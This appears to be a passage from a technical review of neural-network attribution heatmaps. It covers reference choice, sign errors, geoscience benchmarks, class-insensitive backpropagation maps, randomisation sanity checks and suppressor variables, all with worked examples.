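At x = 0 the score is 1, its maximum, and the derivative is −1. Integrated Gradients then gives

- (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 with a black reference;
- (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 with a white reference.

Both answers satisfy completeness. A black reference also has a score of 1, so there is no difference in score to explain, even though this detector responds only to darkness.

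When the input is 0 and the gradient is −1, input×gradient gives 0 × (−1) = 0, and the user can't change the reference. LRP's epsilon and z+ rules have the same problem in the first layer, where they multiply each weight by the input value. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) call such methods "implicit-baseline" because the formula fixes the reference without making it explicit.

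"Zero" here means the value that reaches the network, which may not correspond to a black pixel. Many image pipelines first subtract the average colour of the training images, so zero stands for a mid-grey and the blind spot affects grey pixels instead of black ones.

One possible safeguard is to run the network on the reference and check that the score is close to zero. This would rule out the black reference for the darkness detector, but it doesn't help with a contrast detector. Suppose the contrast detector's score is S = s − m, where s is the brightness of the skin and m is the brightness of a mole. For a black mole on white skin, s = 1 and m = 0, so S = 1.

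| Reference | Score of the reference | Value for skin | Value for mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three references score zero and all three maps are complete, but the first map marks only the skin and the last marks only the mole.

### Benchmarks with contributions that can be calculated

Geoscientists care about signs because a warm patch of ocean can push a forecast up or down. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a test in which the sign and size of every contribution are known. The input is an artificial map of sea surface temperatures at 458 grid points, expressed as deviations from normal. The output is a sum of separate functions, one for each point:

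F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function Cᵢ is made of straight segments with five break points, and Cᵢ(0) = 0. The inputs don't interact, so point i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) compared with a map of zeros. The researchers generated a million maps, trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. The network explained just over 99% of the variance in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

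The correlation between the heatmaps and the true contributions averaged about 0.8 for each of Input×gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP with ε = 0 and removing one input at a time. It averaged almost zero for the gradient map and SmoothGrad.

The derivatives may be correct despite the low figure. If C(x) = 2x, the derivative is 2 everywhere, but the contribution is 2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1. Temperatures were below normal as often as above it, so the cases where the derivative and contribution agreed cancelled out those where they disagreed. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the gradient may still be suitable for measuring sensitivity.

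The z+ rule of LRP had a more serious problem. It multiplies the output by positive fractions at every layer, so all its values have the same sign as the output. One might expect it to leave opposing inputs blank, but it marked many of them as if they were supporting ones. This didn't happen when the researchers explained a linear model. A small network shows how it can happen with hidden layers:

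h1 = ReLU(3a + b)

h2 = ReLU(2b)

S = h1 − h2

At a = b = 1, the score is 4 − 2 = 2. Input b adds 1 through h1 and subtracts 2 through h2, so its contribution is −1. The z+ rule ignores h2 because it lowers the score, and assigns the whole score of 2 to h1. It then splits that 2 between a and b in the ratio 3 to 1, so b gets 0.5, which has the wrong sign.

For the group's second benchmark, described in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) drew circular and square frames on images of 65 by 65 pixels and trained a convolutional network to tell which shape covered more area. The network was right on slightly more than 99% of the test images. If the answer is "square", every pixel of a square frame counts for it and every pixel of a circular frame counts against it, so the correct heatmap has negative values on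 the circular frames.

Correlations with the truth in the example images were roughly as follows:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LRP, composite rule | 0.8–0.9 |
| LRP, composite rule with a flat first step | 0.7 |
| Input×gradient, Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| LRP z+ | 0.1–0.2 |

The composite rule uses the ordinary LRP rule in the fully connected layers, which preserves the sign, and z+ in the convolution layers, which keeps the map smooth. The flat version also spreads each unit's relevance evenly over all its inputs in the lowest layer or layers. Captum's DeepLiftSHAP implements Deep SHAP. PatternAttribution uses the training data to estimate which part of each unit's input carries a signal.

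Two of the three failures that Mamalakis and colleagues named were loss of sign and gradient shattering. Sign was lost under z+ and, less severely, PatternAttribution. Gradient shattering is the breaking up of the derivative into noise as networks get deeper. It was mild here but severe in a second network, almost twice as deep, which counted long bands of water vapour in simulated weather. For that network, the maps from five gradient-based methods were too noisy to interpret. But its accuracy was only 62% and the images had no known answer, so the comparison doesn't show that depth was the cause.

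The researchers exposed the last failure, blindness to zero input, by subtracting 1 from every pixel, which changed the frames from 1 to 0 and the background from 0 to −1. They adjusted the biases in the first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. Input×gradient, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference and most LRP rules then marked the outlines of the frames but left their bodies blank. The gradient map, Deep SHAP and flat LRP hardly changed. Integrated Gradients would also have given its original map if the researchers had moved the reference from 0 to −1 along with the images. The 2021 benchmark couldn't have revealed this failure, because a zero input contributed nothing there by design.

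These correlations have the same weakness as other comparisons with masks based on the data, because the network may not weight the pixels as the labelling rule does. The true maps are evenly filled frames, so a method may get a higher correlation just because its maps are smooth.

Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple three-equation model of chaos. The network explained 99.99% of the variance. They also calculated sensitivities and contributions directly from the equations. The network's heatmap values agreed least with the equations where its forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly in those regions, so a network can forecast well even if its derivatives are wrong. A correlation below 1 between a heatmap and the known answer can therefore come from the network as well as from the explanation method.

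### One temperature, four references

In the follow-up study, *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022; journal version 2023) kept the network and the input fixed and changed only the reference. The network takes one year's temperature map and estimates the global average temperature that the simulated climate would have without its random year-to-year variation. For 2022 its output was 15.4°C, which the researchers explained with Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP.

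| Reference | Output for the reference | Sum of the heatmap | What the heatmap marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map of zeros | about 0°C | +15.4 | mainly a wide belt from 55°S to 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3 | land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | North Pacific and Southern Ocean, weakly |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | most of the globe, with negative values |

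The Himalayas have strongly positive values when the reference is the nineteenth century and strongly negative values when it is the end of the twenty-first, but they do not stand out when the reference is zero. The two methods gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference, so comparing them with different references would have shown large differences that had little to do with the methods.

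A region can differ from the reference without receiving a high value. The 2025 map contained a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific that the 2022 map lacked, but neither method highlighted it. Mamalakis and colleagues take this to mean the network had learned to ignore such temporary variation.

They advise treating classification differently. Because the classes already supply the alternatives, one reference that favours no class should be enough. This advice has a limit, though, because three references with a score of zero gave three different maps for the black mole.

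### Why a correct feature can get a negative value

Noise can put negative specks on a feature that the network uses as positive evidence, so it helps to sum the signed values over the whole feature before interpreting them. If the total is still negative, there are four likely causes, each with its own check.

**Colour channels can cancel.** In the earlier example of a red cell border, the signed derivatives added up to zero. With stronger weights on green and blue, the total can be negative. For a unit that computes red − green − blue, it is −1, so a signed gradient map marks the red border as negative. Looking at the channels separately reveals the cancellation. Contributions can safely be added across channels, so if a complete method gives a pixel a negative total, adding the channels did not cause it.

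**The heatmap may explain one class score when the decision depends on the difference between two.** If a feature lowers the "melanoma" score by 1 and the "harmless mole" score by 3, it makes melanoma more likely because the difference between the scores grows by 2, but a heatmap of the melanoma score shows −1. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged, even if that amount varies with the image. The sign in a map of one score is therefore partly arbitrary.

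The check is to explain the difference S(melanoma) − S(harmless mole) instead. For the gradient, input×gradient and Integrated Gradients, this means subtracting the signed harmless-mole map from the signed melanoma map. If there are many classes, the runner-up's score is a natural choice to subtract. Nielsen and colleagues mention extensions of Grad-CAM that also explain why a network chose one class over another.

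**The sign may come from the choice of reference.** If S = x and the pixel is 0.4, Integrated Gradients gives 0.4 against a black reference (0) and −0.6 against a white one (1). The derivative is 1 throughout, so the sign changes only because the difference between the pixel and the reference does. A user can detect this by trying several references and looking at that difference and the average derivative separately.

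**The feature may really count against the class.** In one of the frame images, the squares covered 270 pixels and the circle 180. The network correctly chose "square", and several methods gave the circle negative values. Those values were correct, because the network would have been more certain without the circle. You can check a suspected case by replacing the feature with background and seeing whether the difference between the class scores rises. As in any deletion test, the replacement has to look natural to the network.

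It makes sense to run the checks in this order, because the removal test needs the right pair of scores and a sensible replacement. Several causes can occur together. In the cell images, DeepLIFT's negative values can't come from adding the channels, because its channel values are contributions. The remaining possible causes are the reference, the single class score and real evidence against the class. The masks contained no negative evidence, but the networks may have learned some. Tjoa and Guan did not run tests that would separate these causes.

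### When to take absolute values

Taking absolute values is easiest to justify for a gradient map, because a white ring on black and a black ring on white can produce opposite derivatives even if the network recognises both equally well. The sign matters little to someone who only wants to know where the network is sensitive. Absolute values are also reasonable when a mask marks every relevant pixel but doesn't record whether each one counts for or against the class.

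Taking absolute values does more harm when the method measures contributions. If the toy network's map (4, −3, 0) becomes (4, 3, 0), its values no longer add up to the score, and the reader can't tell that the second input was evidence against the class.

Taking absolute values also stops noise from cancelling. Suppose a mark has 100 pixels with the value 0.5, and 10,000 background pixels alternate between 0.01 and −0.01. The signed values add up to 50 for the mark and zero for the background. With absolute values, the background adds up to 100, so the mark has a third of the total. Summing over channels or small regions before taking the absolute value avoids much of this loss for contributions. For a signed gradient, summing first brings back the problem with the red border.

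Sign also helps show that two methods measure different things. In the Lorenz-63 experiment, signed gradients had almost no correlation with the maps from input×gradient and LRP (between −0.08 and 0.02). With absolute values, the correlation rose to as much as 0.35. However, correct signs are weak evidence that a method suits the question. Higgs and colleagues found 90 to 100% agreement in sign when they compared methods with the matching calculation from the equations, and 65 to 76% when they compared them with the wrong calculation.

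Some recent tests can't detect sign errors. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares five methods on tables of synthetic data with known contributions, but it converts both the methods' values and the true ones to absolute values. Reversing every sign in a method's output therefore wouldn't change its score. A developer who needs to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it can't rely on that ranking.

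### Which reference to choose

Recent work has clarified the problem but has not settled on a reference for photographs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the all-zero default "often pathological" because black pixels can be features themselves, and because the straight path from black to the photograph begins with images unlike any the network was trained on. The average image has a similar problem, since the average of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey.

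Higgs and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much these unfamiliar images distort heatmaps in realistic models of the Earth system. They cite synthetic experiments in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) as an early sign that the distortion matters.

Averaging over many references makes the result depend less on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a version called Expected Gradients, which usually draws its references from the data. But averaging doesn't necessarily remove the blind spot. If the score is linear in a pixel with weight w, the average of w(x − x′) over all references is w times the difference between x and the average reference value, so a pixel with exactly that value still gets zero.

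The best reference can also depend on the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares references on 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18, using DiffID, a measure on which higher is better:

| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

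The blurred photograph is the best reference for the ordinary straight path and the worst for the new one. This result comes from one network, and we can't tell from the photographs which dark pixels a correct map should have marked.

To explain why a network classified a tissue slide as tumour, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes the reference from slides without tumours. This suits the question of what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue. Mamalakis and colleagues advise choosing a neutral reference, one that favours no class, but their advice suits the different question of why the score is high at all.

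For a small dark feature, the second question is often the useful one. In the earlier example, the heatmap made with the white reference marked the mole because the reference matched the skin and differed only at the mole. For a real photograph, the equivalent reference would show the same skin with the mole painted out. Someone would have to decide what the skin under the mole looks like, and the heatmap would depend on that decision.

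## Why do some heatmaps look the same whatever class is explained?

In the geoscience benchmarks, LRP's z+ rule gave some evidence the wrong sign because it ignores negative contributions at every layer. Ignoring negative numbers can also make a heatmap stop depending on the class. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) made heatmaps for several class scores of a trained VGG-16 network, using one picture of a tabby cat. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, but the maps from Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same, even for classes picked at random.

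Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same problem with the z+ rule. They made one map for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel" from the same picture and scaled both to run from 0 to 1. They report a total difference of 0.000371 between the two maps. Maps like these may outline the cat clearly, but they can't show why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

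### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues begin with a small network with random weights, consisting of one layer of convolution filters with ReLUs and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. They prove that Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image if there are enough filters, even though the network has learned nothing. The gradient map for the same network is noise.

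A filter is active only when it roughly matches the patch of image under it. Guided Backpropagation adds up the active filters using weights that can't be negative. The sum of many filters that all match a patch looks like the patch, whichever class is explained.

Take a patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0), and eight filters made of four patterns with two copies each:

| Filter pattern | Output before ReLU | Active? | Weights of the two copies for class A | Weights for class B |
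|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | yes | 1 and −3 | 1 and −1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | yes | 1 and −1 | 1 and −2 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | no | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | no | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |

The gradient keeps the signs of the weights. For class A it is −2·(1, 1) + 0·(1, −1) = (−2, −2), and for class B it is 0·(1, 1) − 1·(1, −1) = (−1, 1). Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weights first, which leaves (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0) for both classes, the patch at twice the brightness. The classes differed only in their weights, and dropping the negative ones removed that difference.

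The positive weights here are all equal, so the balance is exact. Random weights average out only over many filters. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that it takes at most about a thousand filters to bring the error below 0.1. VGG-16 has only 64 filters in its first layer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a close copy there.

Deconvnet also includes the inactive filters. In the example, these filters add (−1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (−2, 0), which cancels the patch and leaves (0, 0). With random weights, Deconvnet produces noise in this simple network. But most real networks of the time had max-pooling, which usually selects a value from an active filter, so Deconvnet behaves much like Guided Backpropagation in those networks. This selection is imperfect, and Nie and colleagues think that might explain the texture-like artefacts in Deconvnet maps.

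Adding layers hardly changes the argument, but training does. Trained filters match only some kinds of patch, and a patch that matches none of them drops out of the map. The map then recovers only part of the image, which probably explains why Guided Backpropagation shows crisp outlines and leaves out some of the background. The map's apparent selectivity comes from the filters, which are the same for every class.

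### How positive-only rules lose the class

The z+ rule doesn't redraw the image in this way. It loses the class through repeated averaging. At each layer, every unit divides its relevance among the units below it in positive shares, so we can write the step as a matrix of non-negative numbers. Suppose each layer has two units. The first sends 0.7 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second, while the second sends 0.4 and 0.6:

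Z = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

Class A puts all its relevance on the first unit of the top layer, and class B puts all of its on the second. If every layer has the same matrix, the relevance after several layers is:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |
| 8 | (0.5715, 0.4285) | (0.5714, 0.4286) |

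The two classes start with nothing in common but end with practically the same map because the product of the eight matrices is almost a rank-one matrix. The columns of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of a single column, so it turns any vector into a multiple of that column. The class can therefore change only the overall strength or sign of the map. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the difference in strength.

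The matrices in a real network differ from layer to layer, but each new column is still a positive mixture of the old ones, so it lies between them and the columns move closer together. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit with no all-zero column and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, and convolutions mix only neighbouring positions, which slows the approach to rank one, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how close the product gets in practice.

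They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors, passed these down through the network, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly every modified rule reached at least 0.99. Even in a network of six layers, the median for z+ was above 0.999999. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the LRP rule equivalent to input×gradient.

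Negative numbers can keep a method from converging. For example, the matrix [1 −1; 1 1] turns every vector by 45 degrees, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 1) and (−1, 1), then (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and stay at right angles after any number of layers. But a few negative numbers may not be enough, since a common LRP variant that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1 still converged.

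DeepLIFT does not converge because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. If an input reduces the activation of a unit that lowers the score, the input raises the score, so DeepLIFT turns the unit's negative relevance into positive relevance one layer down. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by blocking the mixing, so that positive relevance travelled only along positive weights and negative relevance only along negative ones. This version converged, as they had predicted.

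Subtracting one class's map from another's, as the previous section advised for competing scores, doesn't repair a z+ map. Contrastive LRP does this and produces a picture that differs by class, but the picture shows only the small difference between two very similar maps. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the maps still converge.

They also suggest that few users noticed because most test photographs contain one main object, so a map that marks the object looks right for the predicted class. If the map looks wrong, users can blame the network rather than the map. In some applications, the loss of class information may not matter much. For example, low-level features may be enough to mark signs of Alzheimer's disease that affect the whole brain.

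### Replacing the weights with random ones

A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its heatmaps should look different from those of the trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

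In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the smaller networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network trained this way has learned no real connection between images and labels. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't explain what the correctly trained network learned about that connection.

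The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed as the weights were randomized. For Integrated Gradients and input×gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map's values. The signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but with absolute values it stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible. Both methods multiply by the image, so their maps still look something like the bird even when the numbers multiplying it are random.

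Tjoa and Guan cite this study as showing that Grad-CAM failed, but Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM is sensitive to the weights. One of the study's graphs may have caused the confusion. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness and patterns of two pictures, Grad-CAM scored about as high as the two methods that failed. The method Tjoa and Guan ran on their cells was Guided Grad-CAM, which did fail.

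The result for Guided Backpropagation also needs correcting, because Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the original code that kept its maps and those of Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own tests on VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation still failed when they randomised the last layer, as did Deconvnet, PatternAttribution and the z+ rule, while DeepLIFT passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that maps from DeepLIFT, DeepLiftSHAP and the methods that leave the gradient unmodified change when the weights are randomised.

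### What the randomisation tests can distort

The strongest criticism of the randomisation test comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Most of them also worked on the paper that introduced LRP. They ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the 30 regions that each heatmap ranked highest. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient map, input×gradient and Integrated Gradients, which is nearly the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

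One reason for the mismatch is that SSIM rewards noise. It contains the factor

(2·cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where A and B are the same patch of the two heatmaps and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two patches with a covariance of 0.5 get 0.50. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero and get 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random numbers each time would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from that.

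Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can respond to it, and a correct heatmap leaves the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights connect both to a unit above. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is only about 3%. In a ResNet, skip connections carry the signal past a randomised layer, so even the class scores can stay similar, in which case a correct heatmap should too.

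Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation must respond when the weights change the output. They conclude that the test can pass or fail a method but can't rank the methods that pass.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the data. It uses images that combine objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and their maps differed from those of a random network. This is compatible with image recovery, because each network has its own trained filters and may have learned to ignore the other object. The experiment doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation can separate two classes within one network.

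None of this excuses the methods that failed, because noise can help a method pass but can't make two maps nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues also avoided the problem of randomised weights by comparing a trained network's maps for the true class and a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was close to 1 for the converging methods and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 for the others.

The good deletion scores are weaker evidence than they look. In a photograph with one main object, a map that redraws the object will lead the tester to blur the right regions, even if the map would look the same for any class. Another deletion test, ROAR, retrains the network after removing the pixels. Sixt and colleagues note that Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did worse on ROAR than a random map.

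Researchers are still discussing how to explain these odd maps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the maps show which input information the network used in its decision but don't score the inputs. If so, the maps could still help a user find a misleading cue, but their brightness wouldn't measure importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists failed sanity checks as the typical fault of modified backpropagation, with Guided Backpropagation as its example.

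### Four photographs and one score

Maps that ignore the explained class are easy to miss when a picture shows one object, so the four-photograph grids of Rao and colleagues are a useful check. GridPG, the older test, keeps the ordinary wiring and measures whether a map favours the photograph of the explained class. DiFull disconnects the other photographs to test whether a map marks places with no influence. DiPart, a partly connected variant, tests whether the DiFull results depend on the artificial wiring.

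The researchers made 2,000 heatmaps per method for each setting. They also compared methods at the same layer, because Grad-CAM usually explains only the last few layers, an easier job than tracing the score to the pixels. The main results for VGG19 and ResNet152 were as follows:

| Method and layer | GridPG | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, input×gradient and Integrated Gradients, at the pixels | little better than chance | nearly perfect |
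| Input×gradient and Integrated Gradients, last convolution layer | good, similar to Grad-CAM | nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM, last convolution layer | good | marks both photographs of a repeated class |
| LRP with different rules at different depths, any of the layers | good | nearly perfect |

DiPart gave much the same results as DiFull, so the artificial wiring doesn't seem to cause them. The earlier conference paper, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, found the same pattern on two smaller networks for the methods other than LRP.

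Guided Backpropagation passes DiFull because the derivative with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero, which has little to do with the class. The method can therefore pass even if it only redraws the connected photograph. DiFull detects methods that mark places with no influence, as Grad-CAM does when it averages over positions. It can't detect a method that gives every class the same map of a connected photograph. GridPG can, since such a map must mark all four cells, but a low GridPG score may also come from noise, as it probably does for the gradient map. A user therefore needs both grid tests and a comparison between classes.

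RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records the effect on the score, did poorly in all settings. A pixel outside the right photograph gets credit whenever it shares a mask with pixels inside it. Sliding a small grey window over the image avoids this problem and did well on DiFull.

### Different rules at different depths

LRP's good results in the grid are surprising, because it used the z+ rule in nearly all the convolution layers. The difference lies in the top of the network. Rao and colleagues used a composite like the one in the geoscience test with frames, which keeps the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers. Negative contributions therefore still count where the network weighs the classes against each other. (The first layer gets a special rule because its inputs are pixels with fixed limits.)

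Other composites replace z+ with the milder gamma rule, which gives positive weights extra influence but still counts negative ones:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ zₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) ] · Rⱼ

With γ = 0, the gamma rule is the epsilon rule with a negligible ε, and as γ grows it approaches the z+ rule. For example, suppose the unit ReLU(2a − b) has relevance 1 when a = b = 1. Then a and b receive relevances of 2 and −1 with γ = 0, 1.67 and −0.67 with γ = 0.25 (a common choice), and 1 and 0 with z+.

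Rao and colleagues tried six settings between these extremes. Heatmaps made with γ up to 0.01 located the right photograph poorly, especially at the pixels, while those made with 0.1 and above did well. They attribute this to the sign of the relevance. At the last convolution layer, the epsilon rule gives the right photograph positive relevance and the others negative relevance. A large γ strongly favours positive contributions, which carries those signs down to the pixels unchanged, and GridPG counts only the positive values. By this account, the good score at the pixels comes mostly from the location already found at the last layer.

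Sixt and colleagues reached a similar view. On VGG-16, randomising the upper layers changed the composite maps, but mostly by making regions brighter or dimmer, while the structure within each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, they found that the composite didn't prevent convergence across the whole image. This seems to conflict with the high GridPG scores on ResNet152, but GridPG depends on the strength of the relevance at each position, which the cosine measure ignores.

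The tests therefore support using composite rules to find the region that counts towards a class, but they give much less support for reading the fine lines inside that region as evidence for the class. The composite's lead in the geoscience test doesn't change this, because the filled frames in that test contain little fine detail. A user can check a real case by making heatmaps for two similar breeds from the same dog image. If the region changes in brightness but the same whiskers stand out in both heatmaps, they don't show which whiskers separate the breeds.

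The wiring of the network can mislead even a well-chosen composite. Take a unit that computes

ReLU(x + p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are two copies of the same positive input p. The copies cancel, so p can't affect the output. At x = 1 and p = 3, the z+ rule nevertheless gives p three quarters of the relevance, because it counts p₁ and ignores p₂. Input×gradient gives p zero. Rao and colleagues show that a network can be rewritten so that LRP marks pixels without any influence, even though its output stays the same. In networks with batch normalisation, the user also has to decide how LRP treats those layers, for example by merging each with its neighbour, and that decision can change the map.

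## Why do heatmaps mark pixels that say nothing about the class?

Even a heatmap that changes with the class and the learned weights can mark patches of background that look the same in every class. Such pixels can help the network classify the image, so the marks aren't necessarily noise from the method. For example, a patch of bare wall can show how dark a photograph is, which lets the network correct the brightness of the object. The wall is then a suppressor, an input that helps a model cancel noise but carries no information about the class by itself.

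### Two inputs, one of them pure noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to a linear model with two inputs. The class y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = y + n₁

x₂ = n₂

The noises n₁ and n₂ are Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. A classifier that sees only x₂ can do no better than guess. The best classifier that sees both inputs uses x₂ anyway, with weights proportional to

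(1, −c·s₁/s₂)

If c = 0.8 and both standard deviations are 1, the weights are (1, −0.8). The two noises tend to rise and fall together, so 0.8·x₂ is the best estimate of the noise in x₁, and the model subtracts it. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1, which raises accuracy from 84% to 95%.

If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the weights become (1, −3.2). The gradient map of a linear model is its weights, so x₂, which has no class information, gets a value more than three times as large in magnitude as x₁ does. This is partly due to units, because x₂ varies so little that it needs a large weight to have any effect. The term w₂x₂ has a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for w₁x₁, so a method that measures contributions would usually rank x₁ first.

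For a single input, though, contributions can also favour the suppressor. With the earlier weights (1, −0.8) and the input x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = −1, the score is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. Input×gradient, LRP's epsilon rule, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero reference all give (0.2, 0.8), so they attribute four fifths of the score to x₂. This arithmetic is correct. The low value of x₂ suggests that noise has pulled x₁ down by about 0.8, and the model adds that amount back.

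Wilming and colleagues also find non-zero values for x₂ with SHAP and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input. Deletion tests can't expose the problem because they would give a heatmap a higher score for marking x₂. With the weights (1, −0.8), setting x₂ to zero raises the mean squared error from 0.36 to 1, and setting x₁ to zero raises it to 1.64.

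### What the activation pattern does

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a different way to read a linear model. Their activation pattern replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, S)

For the weights (1, −0.8), the two values are

a₁ = Var(x₁) − 0.8·Cov(x₁, x₂) = 2 − 0.64 = 1.36

a₂ = Cov(x₂, x₁) − 0.8·Var(x₂) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

The suppressor gets exactly zero, because the best model has removed from its output everything that x₂ could predict. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for a₁ would give 0.36, since it leaves out the variance of the class signal. The zero for x₂ is unaffected.)

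This only works if the model has learned the best weights. Here is what happens with the same data when the model corrects for the noise only partly, or not at all:

| Weights | Activation pattern of x₁ | Activation pattern of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.8) | 1.36 | 0 |
| (1, −0.5) | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.8 |

The last model doesn't use x₂ at all, but x₂ still gets 0.8 because the output contains the noise that the two inputs share. The pattern shows which inputs vary together with the output, not which inputs the model uses. In this table, the less a model uses x₂, the higher the pattern value for x₂.

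Wilming and colleagues list a few other methods that give the suppressor x₂ a value of zero, including FIRM, which measures how much the average output varies with the value of one input. All of them use the statistics of the training data, whereas a gradient map uses only the model and one image. But access to the data isn't enough by itself, since a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between inputs still gives x₂ a non-zero value.

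### Suppressors in small linear images

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023; first version 2021) extends the example to a benchmark of 8-by-8-pixel images. The class signal occupies the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, a fixed pattern whose strength varies at random from image to image, occupies the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contains no class information, but a model can use it to estimate how much of the upper left is distractor.

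The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They scored the heatmaps by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random pixel with class information gets a higher value than a random pixel without it, so a map no better than chance scores 0.5.

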